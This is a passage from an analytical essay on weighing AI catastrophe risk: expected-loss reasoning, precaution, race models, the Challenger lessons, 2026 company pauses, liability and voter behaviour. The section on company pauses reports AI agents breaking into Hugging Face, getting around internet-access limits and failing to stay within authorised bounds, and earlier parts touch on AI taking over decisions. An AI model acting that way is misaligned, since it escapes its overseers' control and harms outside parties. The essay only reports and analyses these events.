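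When safety research is just productive enough for Gan's main policy to keep both promises, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, from 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. This may be a worse trade than it looks, because both risk estimates rest on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that is among the more worried, and nobody has measured how far a month of safety research reduces the risk. Gan also distinguishes the danger of creating a more powerful system from the danger of using the present one. Slowing down reduces the first danger only if people use the time to improve safety, and it prolongs the second.

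A delay can also cause irreversible harm, because the people who die during it can't be brought back. But a government that finds its pause is doing harm can at least lift it the next day.

### When the worst case takes over the sum

So far each catastrophe has had one possible loss, but decision-makers often face a range, and sometimes the least likely losses make up most of the expected loss. Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion, a 0.05% chance of losing $10 trillion and a 0.0025% chance of losing $100 trillion. The expected losses are $10 billion, $5 billion and $2.5 billion. Each larger loss adds less to the total than the one before, so an analyst can safely stop after a few. If the chances are 1%, 0.2% and 0.04% instead, the expected losses are $10 billion, $20 billion and $40 billion. Each larger loss now adds more than the one before, and if the pattern continues, the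 total has no limit. Statisticians call a distribution whose extremes stay this likely fat-tailed.

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in his 2009 paper *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that the expected harm from climate change may be infinite. This result follows from two assumptions in his model. The first is that scientists have too little data on how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide to rule out an extreme response. The second is that losses do more and more harm, without limit, as people's consumption approaches zero. A society that based its decisions on that result would give up almost anything to reduce the harm, but Weitzman didn't recommend that. He noted that analysts can make the expected harm finite by capping the worst loss, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap, and there is little data to guide that choice.

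William Nordhaus, whose climate models Weitzman was partly criticising, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that Weitzman's result holds only if the tail is very fat, people are extremely averse to the worst outcomes, and society cannot learn and act in time. A government that sees the climate responding badly can cut emissions faster, so it doesn't have to insure today against every outcome it can't yet rule out.

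For human extinction, Weitzman's infinity disappears if we count only people alive today, because at most eight billion lives can be lost. His point about the cap still holds, because someone who also counts future generations is choosing a much higher cap, and no observation can settle whether that is right. Nordhaus's reply is weaker for AI than for climate change, because worried experts think we might not get the chance to learn and act in time. Growiec and Prettner, for instance, expect that if AI took over the important decisions, people could not regain control of them.

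### The precautionary principle

The best-known alternative to the break-even calculation is the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong form. Governments adopted the weak form in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Hardly anyone would object to that, but it leaves open which measures are cost-effective, so decision-makers still need the break-even rule.

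Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, nobody should go ahead with an activity that might cause serious harm until they have shown that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this rule forbids every option, including doing nothing. A government that bans nuclear power because of possible accidents may end up with more coal smoke, and a regulator that delays a drug because of possible side effects leaves patients without it. Sunstein argued that people fail to notice this because they look at the risks of only one option.

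The objection applies to AI, because the strong precautionary principle forbids both releasing a powerful system and holding it back. Releasing it might cause a catastrophe, while holding it back might lead to deaths it would have prevented or let a careless rival get ahead.

But the two harms may not be equally bad, and Sunstein accepts that this matters. He defends a narrower rule that when nobody can estimate a catastrophe's probability, governments should give special attention to the worst case, as long as avoiding it doesn't cost too much or create dangers of the same kind. This rule gives some support to precautions against AI catastrophe, but less to a long pause, which would be expensive and which some people think would raise the chance of a catastrophe.

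### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

The last objection is that the break-even rule can justify absurd things. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2007, a stranger threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people unless you give him money. You don't believe him, but if you give his threat even a one-in-a-billion chance of being real and he threatens a trillion people, the expected loss from refusing is 1,000 lives, and he can raise the number if you still refuse.

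In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger threatens to kill an enormous number of people unless you give him your money. Most philosophers think you should refuse, but they disagree about why. Some say that the probability you assign to his threat should fall at least as fast as the number of people rises, because it is easier to threaten more deaths than to cause them. Others put a limit on how bad any outcome can be judged to be. Others would ignore any probability below some threshold, which is a simple rule but allows small risks to add up. If the threshold were one in a million, a factory could release a thousand different poisons, each with a one-in-two-million chance of killing everyone, and ignore the risk from each, although the combined risk would be about 1 in 2,000.

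The worry is serious for arguments that count all future people. If 10 million billion people might live after us, and we value each of them at $10 million, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a billion would be worth $100 trillion, more than three years of American output. For this reason, Shulman and Thornley say that democratic governments can't base their policy on concern for the distant future, though they are sympathetic to it. When a government counts only the 335 million Americans alive today, the same reduction is worth about $3.4 million, which might pay for a small research team but wouldn't justify stopping an industry.

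None of this shows that a government may ignore a 1% or 10% chance of catastrophe, because those probabilities aren't tiny. The levee protects against a 1% yearly chance, and hardly anyone would call that a case of Pascal's mugging. Seat belts protect against a much smaller risk, since about one American in 8,000 dies on the roads each year. A critic may well think the 1% chance of catastrophe is an invented number, but that is an objection to the evidence and needs a different answer.

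The probability that a measure makes the difference can be very small even if the catastrophe is fairly likely. A testing rule that cuts the risk by 0.001 percentage points has a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, and a legislator may feel that he is being asked to pay for something that will almost certainly make no difference. He would be right to ask how anyone knows that the figure isn't zero. But if the evidence for it is good, he shouldn't reject the rule just because the figure is small. A hundred such rules whose effects added up would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, a reduction worth $3.4 trillion, and a legislature that rejected each one for contributing too little would lose all of that benefit.

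## What do AI developers gain and lose by acting on the estimate?

A company deciding whether to release a dangerous AI system can use the same break-even rule as a government, but with different numbers. It counts its own profit and losses, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. So even if the company accepts the same probability of catastrophe as everyone else and calculates correctly, it can reach a decision that is bad for them.

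### A company with less to lose

Suppose a successful AI system would be worth 50 to society, including 5 in profit for the company that builds it. (The unit could be $100 billion, but only the proportions matter.) A catastrophe would cost society 1,000. It would cost the company only 10, because a company can't lose more than it has. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the expected results of going ahead are:

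- for society, 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −55
- for the company, 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = +3.5

Society should refuse the system if the chance of catastrophe is above 4.8%, but the company makes money on average until the chance reaches 33%. Between those figures, the company can expect to profit from releasing a system that society would be better off without.

The gap also affects whether the company takes precautions. Testing that cut the risk from 10% to 5% would be worth 52.5 to society and 0.75 to the company. If the tests cost the company 1, it would lose money by running them.

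The example leaves out that the company's managers would also die in an extinction, and that they may care about other people. A manager who gives weight to either would stop at a lower level of risk. Contracts make stopping less attractive. Anthropic has committed to nearly $900 billion of computing spending, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*, and can't cancel most of its cloud agreements, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Suppose the company in the example must pay 3 for computers even if it never builds the system, and the profit of 5 is what remains after that payment. Stopping now would lose it 3 instead of nothing, so it should go ahead unless the risk is above 53%.

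### When a rival carries on

Now suppose two equally good companies are racing to build the system, and only the winner earns the 5. If one drops out, the other still builds the system but hurries slightly less, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. If a catastrophe happens, each company loses 10, whoever causes it.

At a 10% risk, each company expects to gain 1.25 by racing. A company that drops out expects to lose 0.9, because it has given up any chance of the profit and its rival may still ruin it. At a 25% risk, the figures are:

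| | Chance of catastrophe | Company A expects | Company B expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 25% | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Only B races | 24% | −2.4 | +1.4 |
| Neither races | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Both companies would be better off if neither raced, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. An executive who says he would slow down if his rivals did may therefore mean it, but one with no wish to slow down could safely say the same if he expected his rivals to refuse. At a 10% risk, the companies wouldn't even want an agreement to stop, because racing is profitable for both, although society expects to lose 55.

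These results depend heavily on how much the risk falls when one company stops. If A's withdrawal cut the risk from 25% to 5%, perhaps because B followed A's example, A would lose slightly less by stopping than by racing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he describes a "race to the top" in which one company's good practices spread because rivals want the same staff and customers. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in that practice. This could plausibly spread a testing method, but it is less likely to spread a long pause, because a rival gains more from ignoring a pause than from ignoring a test.

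*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams building AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

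Suppose there are n teams and none knows how capable any of them is. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when the safety level s is μ/(e × n), and the teams take full precautions if this value is 1 or more.

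The table applies the paper's formulas to a race with μ = 1, where dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest capability to the highest.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
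| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

A disaster is more likely when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other and, more surprisingly, when they know more about each other's capabilities. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team always wins, but it takes fewer precautions when it can see a rival close behind. AI companies publish test scores for each new model, so they know roughly how close their rivals are.

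The model is too simple to treat its percentages as forecasts. It has a single race with one winner, and no customers or governments that might punish carelessness. But it shows that a race can be dangerous even when a disaster is the worst outcome for every team, so that there is no externality between the company and the public. Making the companies pay for the damage would therefore not by itself end such a race.

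### From one in 100 to one in 100,000

A probability estimate can also change before it reaches the people who make the decision. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

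Engineers disagreed with each other as well as with managers. For the main engines alone, an independent engineer estimated 1 or 2 failures in 100 flights, NASA's engineers at its Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300, and engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000. The Marshall engineers' managers again estimated 1 in 100,000.

The shuttle's earlier successes were weak evidence of safety, though managers often treated them as proof. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight, and if the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 79% chance that the first 24 would all return safely. There had also been signs of danger on those flights. Hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, in one case a third as deep as it took to make a ring fail in a test. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman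 replied that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, and that a beam cracked a third of the way through would not give a bridge a safety factor of three.

On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA to wait because they feared that the cold would stop the rings from sealing. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the commission that they had been asked to prove the launch was unsafe, when contractors normally had to prove it was safe. Their evidence about the cold was too limited to prove that the launch was unsafe, but it would have been enough to stop the launch under the usual burden of proof.

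Feynman suggested that the managers may have given their figure to reassure the government so that it would keep funding NASA, or may have sincerely believed it because they communicated so badly with their engineers. Senior managers kept telling the commission that they had known nothing of the problems at lower levels, according to Hackaday (2017). The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this lack of communication between levels "structural secrecy", according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*.

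At AI companies, the estimate doesn't obviously get lower as it passes from staff to executives. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Hubinger, who works for him, said "over 10%" for the narrower outcome of extinction. Anthropic is less definite when it addresses investors. Its prospectus says that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which fits almost any probability. Mowshowitz, who read the document closely, found that it mentions existential risk only briefly.

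Another of Feynman's findings may be more relevant to AI. NASA tended to change a safety rule when its engineers could not meet it in time for a flight. At first, it allowed an engine part to run for only half as long as two samples had each run without failure. It ended up letting some turbine blades run for as long as the earliest cracks found by then had taken to appear.

### What the companies gave up in 2026

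Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising safeguards in proportion to the risks from its models. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and its new policy was not to pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This resembles NASA's changing rules, but a company in the two-company race would do the same, since pausing without a lead gives up the profit and barely lowers the risk. The new wording is probably a more honest description of what Anthropic would have done anyway.

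OpenAI's pauses followed actual incidents. In July its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September it paused training again after an agent got around limits on its internet access. That month the Wall Street Journal also reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. The pauses delayed OpenAI's work and probably reduced its sales. But a break-in exposes the company to lawsuits and investigations, so a company that cared only about its own losses might have done the same.

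That September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then negotiate worldwide. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access whatever its rivals did. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this commitment lets others check what Anthropic does but doesn't slow it down, and that the agreement between companies would need an exemption from American competition law. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

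Altman agreed and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". Neither man endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

In the second essay, Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It would use the time to protect the model against theft and improve its behaviour. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and similar work and was moving more than 100 others. The company will also try waiting 14 days before using a new leading model to make later models more capable.

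Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. He thinks the 14-day wait would do more, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over that research. But his estimates measure only speed, and the pretraining delay could be worth far more than three days if the extra staff prevent someone from stealing the model.

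Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic had also already told investors about a delay of more than a month, listing it as a business risk. The biggest sacrifice the piece mentions came earlier, when Amodei says Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

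| Action | What the company gave up | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | Sales and part of its lead | The release date, but not the reason |
| OpenAI pauses part of its training in August | Two weeks of that training | Not directly |
| Anthropic admits evaluators | Control over unfavourable findings | Yes, once they publish |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks on its next model | No |
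| Anthropic waits 14 days | Some research speed | Perhaps, through the evaluators |
| Altman and Musk agree with pacing | Nothing | Nothing to check |

Anthropic wants the law to require every leading company to observe a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the waiting period it is trying alone. The two-company race explains the difference, because a company loses much less from a delay when its rivals must wait too.

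Anthropic made the November announcement eleven days after its shares began trading. It had raised more than $100 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and its seven founders had sold over 23 million shares, according to KBBI's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). At $83 each, those shares brought in about $1.9 billion. OpenAI may list its shares as early as 2027.

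New shareholders want growth, but they can't easily force Anthropic to race. Mowshowitz explains that a single share entrusted to the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The company's legal form also requires it to balance profit against the responsible development of AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). These arrangements allow the founders to give up profit for safety but don't require it. Mowshowitz also interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI, which is the process Amodei wants to slow down.

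### Do they mean it?

In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people to get rules that would suit it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reported the charge but concluded that Anthropic's leaders weren't faking their concern. Others see the warnings as marketing. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, says one reading of the September essay is that it was a ploy ahead of the share sale.

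The dates count somewhat against the marketing explanation, since Amodei says he began working on AI's risks in 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risks in the prospectus, compared with 38 for SpaceX, which owns xAI. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because investors can sue over a risk that a company hid, so its lawyers have good reason to list everything. If Anthropic mainly used danger to attract investors, it would probably have stressed the danger when addressing them, but Mowshowitz thinks it played the danger down. It did tell them that AI could change the economy more than electricity did, so it was certainly promoting the technology's power.

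Several details of Amodei's proposal make it less likely to be a plan to burden competitors. A company with that aim would probably ask for expensive audits, protection from lawsuits for anyone who passed them, and a ban on stricter state laws. Amodei does ask for mandatory audits, which a rich company can afford more easily than a poorer one close behind it. But his rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the rules should not protect a company from liability. The waiting period would probably also hurt the company with the best model most. However, Amodei gives up nothing by proposing these rules until a legislature takes them up.

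A company can also want rules for its rivals in good faith. Anthropic told investors that a serious accident at any leading AI company could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business.

Choices where the motives would lead to different actions would be better evidence. We would expect someone who is only marketing to stop warning once the warnings start to lose customers, and a company that wants to burden its rivals to lobby for exceptions that suit itself when a bill reaches the committee stage. If Anthropic's leaders believe what they say, their private estimates should match their public ones, and we would expect them to hold back a model even while a competitor overtakes them. Amodei has said he will extend the pretraining delay if the security work isn't good enough by January. If he extended it while OpenAI released a better model, that would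 be strong evidence that he meant it. Starting pretraining on time would be weak evidence either way, because the security work might be finished.

Sincerity also doesn't guarantee caution. In the two-company race, both executives would keep going even if they believed in the 25% risk. Albergotti quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are genuinely worried but calls the company hypocritical for building AI anyway. The staff's sincerity matters mainly to people who treat their warnings as evidence of how large the risk is, because a warning made to sell a product would not be evidence.

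### Making the company pay

If a company had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would have the same reason as everyone else to avoid causing harm. The company in the first example earns a tenth of what society gains from success. It would stop at the same 4.8% risk as society if it also stood to lose 100, a tenth of what society loses, but it has only 10 to lose.

Liability works well for accidents that the company can afford. Suppose a company has assets of 10, and there is a 10% chance of an accident that would cost other people 8. If the company has to compensate them, its expected loss is 0.8, which equals the expected harm. But the company can't lose more than 10, so it has no financial reason to reduce the damage from a catastrophe from 1,000 to 100.

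At $10 million per death, Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation would cover compensation for 150,000 deaths. Victims could collect less than that, because the shares would be worth much less after a disaster. At the end of June, before the share sale, the company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to compensate for about 13,000 deaths.

How much a developer could lose also depends on the kind of liability it faces. Amodei wants companies to pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care. Under that rule, a careful company pays nothing if its system causes harm, and a court has to decide what reasonable care means for a technology that nobody fully understands. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm however careful it was. Amodei thinks liability is not enough without regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees.

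Insurance can turn a possible future loss into a certain cost today. An insurer that sees a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion claim must charge at least $100 million a year on average. A developer that halves the risk can save $50 million a year, and the insurer has its own reasons to check that the safeguards work. But Anthropic warned in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

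The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts charge companies extra for small accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose an AI system does $10 million of damage in an incident that had a 1-in-1,000 chance of becoming a $100 billion disaster. The court would add $100 million to the bill, so the company would pay for part of the catastrophic risk while it still had the money. Companies could only pay for the risk of extinction in advance, because no court would exist afterwards. But the court would have to choose a probability. If it thought the chance was 170 times smaller, a gap like the one between the sceptics and the concerned forecasters, it would add only about $590,000.

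## What do voters reward and punish?

A voter would lose as much in a catastrophe as the head of an AI company would, but would lose almost none of the profit if the government delayed a new AI system. So voters have more reason than companies to want caution. But voters have much less reason to find out which politician would provide it, because one vote is unlikely to change the result.

Suppose one candidate for president would pass a law that cuts the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. At $10 million a life, the law is worth $10,000 to each American. If a voter has a one-in-10-million chance of deciding the election, choosing the right candidate is worth a tenth of a cent to her, too little to justify an evening of reading about AI. If she cares about all 335 million Americans as much as she cares about herself, the same vote is worth $335,000, enough to justify the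 reading.

Even the second kind of voter has trouble judging politicians afterwards. If no disaster happens, as with the year-2000 bug, voters can't tell from the outcome alone whether the precaution worked or was never needed.

### Spending before and after a disaster

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether Americans reward presidents for preparing for natural disasters. They compared county results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in each county over the three years before each election. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control. Their method compares each county with itself over time and accounts for national swings, so a county's usual politics can't explain the result.

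When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Presidents seem to have responded to this incentive. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness.

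Yet preparedness seems to have been good value. Healy and Malhotra estimate that spending 1% more on it over two election cycles reduced disaster damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the extra $6.7 million of spending saved about $49.4 million, or about $7.37 per dollar. Flood defences also keep working in later cycles, but they wear out, and future savings are worth less than present ones. To account for both, Healy and Malhotra count each cycle's saving at about a third less than the one before, and estimate a total saving of about $15 per dollar.

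These figures are rough, and the margin of error on the $7.37 runs from about $1.60 to $13. They are also averages, and if the government builds the most useful defences first, each additional dollar will save less than the one before. But even if each dollar spent saved only $2, it would be strange for voters to give no credit.

Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations. Voters didn't reward projects that a president had started and finished within one term, so confusion over who deserved the credit is probably not the main reason. Spending in the final year had about the same effect as spending over three years, which suggests that voters don't just respond to the most recent spending. They could still be present-biased, since someone with a good memory can care little about future floods. The clearest pattern was that voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals but not relief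 spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris. Since 99.6% of preparedness spending also went to shared needs, voters may simply have been rewarding direct payments.

If so, precautions against AI catastrophe are at a disadvantage with voters, because safety tests don't pay people directly. After an extinction, there would also be no relief for voters to reward.

A vivid disaster can change this for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of Californians voted to borrow $4.1 billion for flood control. The measure won 67% in Los Angeles County, which most of the new defences would not protect. In New Orleans, 30% of residents in late 2006 named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named flood protection as their top concern. The second survey asked for one answer instead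 of two, but that can't explain most of the fall.

### Why a sensible voter might punish prevention

Leaders can also get re-elected despite spending too little on preventing disasters when voters are neither forgetful nor greedy. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) models elections in which politicians know their own motives but voters don't. The voters are fully rational and certain that their leaders underspend on prevention, but they re-elect them at very high rates.

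A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose half of all mayors are honest and the other half take bribes from builders. The river is dangerous in three towns out of ten. An honest mayor would build a levee only in those towns, while a corrupt one would build a levee anywhere. Voters can't judge the danger or see the bribes.

Out of 100 mayors, 15 honest ones and 50 corrupt ones want to build. A mayor who builds has only a 23% chance of being honest, compared with 50% for a newcomer, so voters are better off replacing her. If mayors value their jobs more than a levee or a bribe, none of them builds. Voters then learn nothing about who is honest and have no reason to replace anyone. They know that three in ten towns need a levee and don't have one, but a new mayor would face the same suspicion and wouldn't build either.

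In this example, an honest mayor could use an independent engineer's report on the river to prove that the levee was necessary. Explaining the risk better would not help, because everyone already understands the odds and takes the future into account. AI laws raise the same suspicion. A voter who has heard David Sacks accuse Anthropic of frightening people to get favourable rules can't easily tell a useful testing law from one that mainly helps a large company, and she has some reason to distrust a politician who proposes either.

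### When voters know about the spending

Election results can't show whether a voter doesn't value prevention or never heard about it. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short therefore asked people directly in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024). In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to put preventing disasters ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Most Trump voters and most people who distrust the government also wanted prevention to come first.

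Participants also judged imaginary governors who were seeking re-election. Some governors had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief. Others had left spending alone to avoid those tax rises and cuts. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. It raised the share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

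This result is compatible with Healy and Malhotra's, because the survey told everyone what the governor had done, whereas few real voters hear about a flood-control budget. They do see relief, because it arrives just after a disaster has been in the news. Healy and Malhotra also noticed a possible exception to their finding. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of up to $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in preparing for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000, the president's party did 1.9 points better in those places than elsewhere. Other differences between the places could explain this, but it is what we would expect if voters reward prevention they know about.

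People may also give an admirable answer in a survey because they give up nothing by doing so. To check, Gilens and colleagues looked for real votes and found 11 disaster-prevention proposals that state legislatures had put to voters at general elections since 1990. Voters approved nine of them, or 82%, compared with 75% of all proposals that legislatures put to voters. With so few cases, one more defeat would have lowered the figure to 73%. The votes suggest that voters do value prevention, about as much as other things legislatures ask them to approve.

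The survey also gives some evidence against the explanation about corrupt mayors. Participants didn't think the risk of misspent money was an especially good reason to prefer relief. But the hypothetical governors had no ties to the construction business, so participants had little reason to suspect corruption.

Politicians may make the problem worse by misjudging their voters. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Legislators who believe this have little reason to publicize what they have prevented, and voters can't reward them for it if they don't hear about it. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, both parties support it, and officials explain that it is necessary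 to avoid catastrophic losses. Those conditions are harder to meet for AI than for floods, because when an official explains why an AI law is needed, some expert will soon dispute it.

### The 2026 midterms

AI was an issue in the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026. Most of the argument was about data centres, the buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), Democrats won control of Congress, and groups that had spent heavily to support pro-AI candidates struggled to get them elected.

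In NBC News's exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. Reason based the headline *It was a data center election after all* (2026) on a majority like this. But Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, reports that much larger shares gave one of those two answers about government corruption (90%), the cost of living (89%), the war in Iran (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%), compared with 56% for AI and data centres. NBC's question also combined AI with data centres, so the results don't separate voters worried about their electricity bills from those worried about human extinction.

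Other polls found much lower figures by asking in different ways. The last three rows below come from a TrueDot.ai poll that OpenAI paid for.

| What voters reported | Share |
|---|---|
| AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor (NBC) | 56% |
| AI data centres were crucial (AP) | About 25% |
| Candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| The same, when the poll first asked whether the positions had any influence | 33% |
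| Data centres were the most important issue | 3% |

TrueDot randomly divided its participants between the questions that produced the 57% and 33% figures, so the 24-point gap comes from the wording. When a pollster asks how much something mattered, many people politely give it some credit. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but the comparison is sound regardless of who paid for it. The gap is also a reason to treat NBC's 56% as a high estimate.

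Local votes were much more one-sided. Lundry tracked 47 measures on data centres in ten states, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, usually with more than three-quarters of the vote. Two other counts also include only one defeat for restrictions. Associated Press' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* gives 44 wins in the 45 contests where counting was complete, and The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) gives 40 in 41. The totals probably differ partly because the lists include different kinds of measures. Lundry included planning rules that never mention data centres, and The Conversation included a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage.

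These measures were mostly in places where people already objected, and only about 260,000 people voted on them. But in NBC's national poll, 76% of respondents also opposed a new data centre in their own community.

The type of measure made a large difference. When the ballot asked whether people wanted data centres, an average of 81% chose restriction. For the five measures that only set up a procedure, such as a public vote on big developments, the average was 51%. The one defeat was in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of the 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required large industrial projects to go through an outside review and a public hearing first. Five small contests are weak evidence, but they are relevant to people who want AI safety laws, because most of those laws also consist of reviews and procedures.

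### Electricity bills or fear of AI?

Lundry thinks voters were angry about the cost of living, and that a data centre was the one part of it they could vote down. That would mean the election has little to do with how voters weigh the dangers of AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that data centres represent people's fear of losing their jobs to AI as well as rising energy prices. If he is right, the election may be an early sign that people will vote for caution.

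Surveys that asked for reasons support Lundry more than Steinhauser, though not because of bills alone. In TrueDot's poll, 23% named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centres, 15% harm from AI, 15% strain on the power grid and 13% water use. In an August survey reported by The Conversation, 1,000 people answered in their own words, and 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% distrust of AI and its industry, and only 10% the cost of utilities. About one person in seven named harm from AI or distrust of it in each survey, but people named bills much more often when the pollster suggested them.

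A New Jersey poll also helps separate the two explanations. Voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 65% opposed one in their own town. Fear of AI could account for some of the 40% who opposed them nationally, but it can't easily explain the extra 25 points, because someone who fears what AI will do should object to a data centre wherever it is.

The best evidence for Steinhauser is in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Most voters thought AI does more harm than good, and those voters opposed a local data centre, while voters who expected AI to help society were more open to one. The two opinions are linked, but either could cause the other. For example, people whose town is fighting a data centre may come to dislike AI because of it.

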